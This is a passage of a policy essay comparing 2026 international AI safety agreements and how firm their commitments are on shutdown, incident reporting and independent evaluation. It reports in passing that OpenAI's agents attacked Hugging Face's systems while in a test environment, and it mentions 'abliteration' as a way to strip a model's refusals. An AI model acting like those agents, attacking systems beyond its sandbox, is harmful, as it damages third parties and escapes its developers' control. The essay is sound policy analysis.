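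The difference probably comes from Trump's choice of words, not from a disagreement about policy, but it could still cause trouble when officials decide what to discuss. "Superintelligence" normally refers to AI well beyond today's, so a government that wanted to avoid discussing its current models could argue that the dialogue was about future ones.

The dialogue has an advantage over the other texts because its two parties, the United States and China, have most of the computing power needed to train frontier models. An incident channel also serves both countries' interests. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. Washington would want to explain quickly, and Beijing would want to hear the explanation before deciding how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons.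 But an incident channel helps only if the company tells its government about the incident in time.

### The Paris Declaration

Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed four months after one company's agents had attacked the other.

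The verbs show how much the signatories were willing to promise. Frontier developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Earlier promises were about care before release, and the attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap that this commitment now covers. Governments commit to offer confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation.

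Other passages use weaker verbs. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do this, so a firm promise to prevent it would have been hard for Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release such models. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing incident reports and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

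The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the obvious national authority is the US government, which did not sign and relies on the voluntary Accord. European regulators can set conditions for models the companies sell in Europe, but the Declaration gives them no new power over training in California.

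### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "tipping point". His government was dealing with a cyberattack on its welfare department that it believed AI tools had made possible. According to IBTimes UK, he claimed that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

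Burnham proposed four principles for an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to spot problems and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents. Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI, including in science and medicine.

Burnham wants leaders to agree the Compact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before then. Officials therefore have a year to make the principles precise, whereas the Paris signatories set themselves no such deadline.

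Getting every G20 member to agree will be difficult. The group consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Nine of the 21 members were on the Call's original list or signed the Paris Declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Turkey. The other twelve include the United States, China, India and Russia. At the UN in September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards", while Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any pre-emptive regulation. Burnham may have to choose between a text that Trump would accept and one with firm duties.

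### The Dumfries House Principles

In September, King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his foundation's headquarters in Scotland, and asked them to consider a shared set of principles. Companies, officials and academics then worked on the text in confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations. Ditchley published ten principles on 4 December, and the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch them.

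Some of the principles could have come from almost any earlier list, such as that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. A more pointed one, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, and not just approve it as a formality. Under that rule, an official who spent ten seconds on each case and accepted all the software's recommendations would not count as deciding.

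The drafters also took up the idea of red lines, saying that limits on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The 2025 campaigners had wanted governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026, and the drafters repeated the request less than a month before that deadline.

The companies endorsed the principles but do not appear to have signed them, though news outlets disagree about whether they did. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". Freedom Bunker, also citing the BBC, reports that they agreed to the principles but none formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's launch statement, which IT-Online (2026) carries, supports Freedom Bunker's account. It lists no signatories and describes discussions aimed at principles that the participants could "collectively" champion.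 Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown their support by helping with the draft and attending the reception.

The distinction matters less than usual, because the principles provide for no enforcement or reporting. The foundation says they are limits against which people "might judge" their choices, and do not prescribe a regulatory system. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the researcher Andrew Rogoyski, who thinks the king could convene the companies partly because royalty is glamorous and partly because Britain is not competing with the United States and China for the lead in AI. The king, who has no power to make anyone follow the principles, hoped they would encourage people to "translate principle into practice", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*.

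### How firm is the promise of independent evaluation?

Independent evaluation appears in four of the six responses, which makes it a good test of what their authors were prepared to promise.

| | Who has the duty | What evaluators examine | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control** | Companies, none of which endorsed it | The risks of a model | Evaluators get "sufficient access" |
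| **White House Accord** | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's own controls work | Unqualified, with auditors due by 31 December |
| **Paris Declaration, joint promise** | All signatories | Compliance with official safety standards throughout a model's life | "Strict compliance" |
| **Paris Declaration, developers' promise** | Frontier developers | Models | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
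| **Manchester Compact** | Developers | How well a company manages risks | Not yet drafted |

Suppose a company plans to release a model in a month, and an evaluator asks for two weeks' access to a version without safeguards, to find out what the model can do. Under the Call, the company should agree if the evaluator needs this access to assess the risks. Under the Accord, the company could refuse, because its auditor has to assess only whether the controls work. The first Paris promise would probably support the evaluator if a national authority had set a standard for such tests. Under the second, the company could object that two weeks was out of proportion to the risk.

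The developers' promise in Paris is the weakest of these. It has a second qualification, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already restricts evaluators could keep doing so. Elsewhere in the text, the signatories refer to the "absolute necessity" of rigorous standards for evaluation.

This fits the earlier point that companies have more reason to prefer vague wording when someone may hold them to it. The leaders behind the Call could write a strict duty because they were asking it of companies that had not agreed to anything. The version that companies helped write in Paris included qualifications. But even the Call is ambiguous. It asks for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", so a company could argue that only the testing has to be mandatory.

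The Accord fits the pattern less well, because companies signed an unqualified promise. They probably found it acceptable because they choose their own auditors and help write the standards. An audit of controls may also be more useful than it sounds. If an auditor had checked whether OpenAI's test environment was isolated, the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened. A requirement to test models before deployment would not have prevented it, because the agents were already in a test.

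The Accord is also the only one of these texts in which the duty became firmer. In September the companies promised to work with an auditor, and in December they accepted a date for hiring one. Trump had a task force to pursue the matter, while nobody has a similar job for the Call or the Paris Declaration.

### Do the principles accumulate?

Governments often defend repeated declarations by saying that each one builds on the last. If they are right, a later text should keep the duties in earlier ones and add to them. The Paris signatories listed five pieces of groundwork: the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's AI meeting in Evian, a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September, and the Call for Control. Two of these are meetings, so only three texts can be compared.

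The Hiroshima Process provides the best case that commitments build from one declaration to the next. Few of the companies' first reports included safety test results. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare results as well as descriptions of procedures.

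The duty to have a way of shutting models down during training and internal use goes beyond most of what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but the Paris text includes no commitment to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to refrain from developing a model that exceeds them. A company could therefore meet the duty without having decided when to shut a model down. The signatories said they were building on existing frameworks, so they may have assumed that the Seoul promises still applied. That assumption is weak for Mistral, which signed in Paris after failing to publish its safety framework on time.

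The Paris text is mostly weaker than the Call. The leaders who endorsed the Call wanted mandatory testing, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work on an international institution. Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories agreed to evaluation "where appropriate" and to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain accepted both texts, so they settled for weaker wording to get companies and four more countries to sign.

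Accepting more modest terms in Paris may have been a reasonable trade for company support. Nine companies accepted duties there, whereas none had endorsed the Call, and a modest promise from a developer may do more than a strict demand that it ignores. But the gain is limited because Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

The Paris list also omits the White House Accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI had signed six weeks earlier. The Accord's promise of an external auditor is firmer than the one the two companies made in Paris. The omission may mean little, because the word "including" introduces the list and governments outside the United States had no part in the Accord. Still, a critic who wanted to hold Anthropic to its strongest promise on evaluation would have to look beyond the Paris list to find it.

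### Three objections

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin campaign group, argued that the Call would waste time. According to cash.ch, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told journalists that society was losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a global agreement would take years and companies would carry on in the meantime. He thought the EU and the US government could act immediately by enforcing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected the irresponsible conduct to end quickly if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

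Fines on that scale are possible. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. Prison is less likely, because hacking laws usually require proof that someone intended to break into a system. OpenAI's staff do not appear to have intended their agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents themselves cannot be defendants.

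Supporters of the Call can also reply that existing laws apply only within a jurisdiction and may not cover a model trained elsewhere. But that is a reason to work on a new institution as well as enforce existing laws, and Spielkamp is right that governments can enforce those laws without a new declaration. Von der Leyen could pursue a case under the AI Act while other governments discuss the institution.

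Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to coordination itself. After the September meeting at Dumfries House, he argued that each company is responsible for deploying its products safely and that the industry should not agree to a joint pause. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would have to pause, so it has a commercial reason to oppose a pause. His argument still deserves an answer, and it is close to the premise of the Accord, which Huang signed.

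Whether individual responsibility is enough depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose delaying a model for more tests would cost a company $200 million in sales but remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The delay would save society $500 million in expected damage. A company that had to pay for all of the damage would wait, but one that had to pay for only a tenth would save just $50 million by waiting, so it would release the model.

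Huang's principle can therefore work if the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which is also what AlgorithmWatch wants. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or that kills people, whom money cannot compensate. Huang may partly agree. Days after the meeting, he said in an interview that if labs cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". But a company that thought its model was safe would not shut itself down, so someone else would have to decide whether it should close.

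Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who welcomed the Dumfries House Principles, said more bluntly that the recent cyberattacks meant companies could no longer act as if they decide what happens, according to Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*. He also criticised governments that respond to such incidents by offering developers tax breaks and data centre sites.

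The US government objects to international regulation, particularly rules that countries adopt before a harm has occurred. Reasonable arguments support this position. Early rules may target the wrong danger, and if every country adopts the same rule, nobody can learn whether a different rule would have worked better. A government that imposes strict rules on its own companies may also help rivals abroad.

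The incidents of 2026 weaken the first part of that case, since a rule against letting test systems attack other companies would no longer be pre-emptive. Competition from abroad can also be a reason for an international agreement. The Accord commits six American companies to pay for auditors and internal teams, but Chinese developers made no such promise to Trump. If he wants Chinese developers to bear similar costs, he will need China's government to impose them, and the most direct way to ask is through the dialogue that he and Xi agreed to in September.
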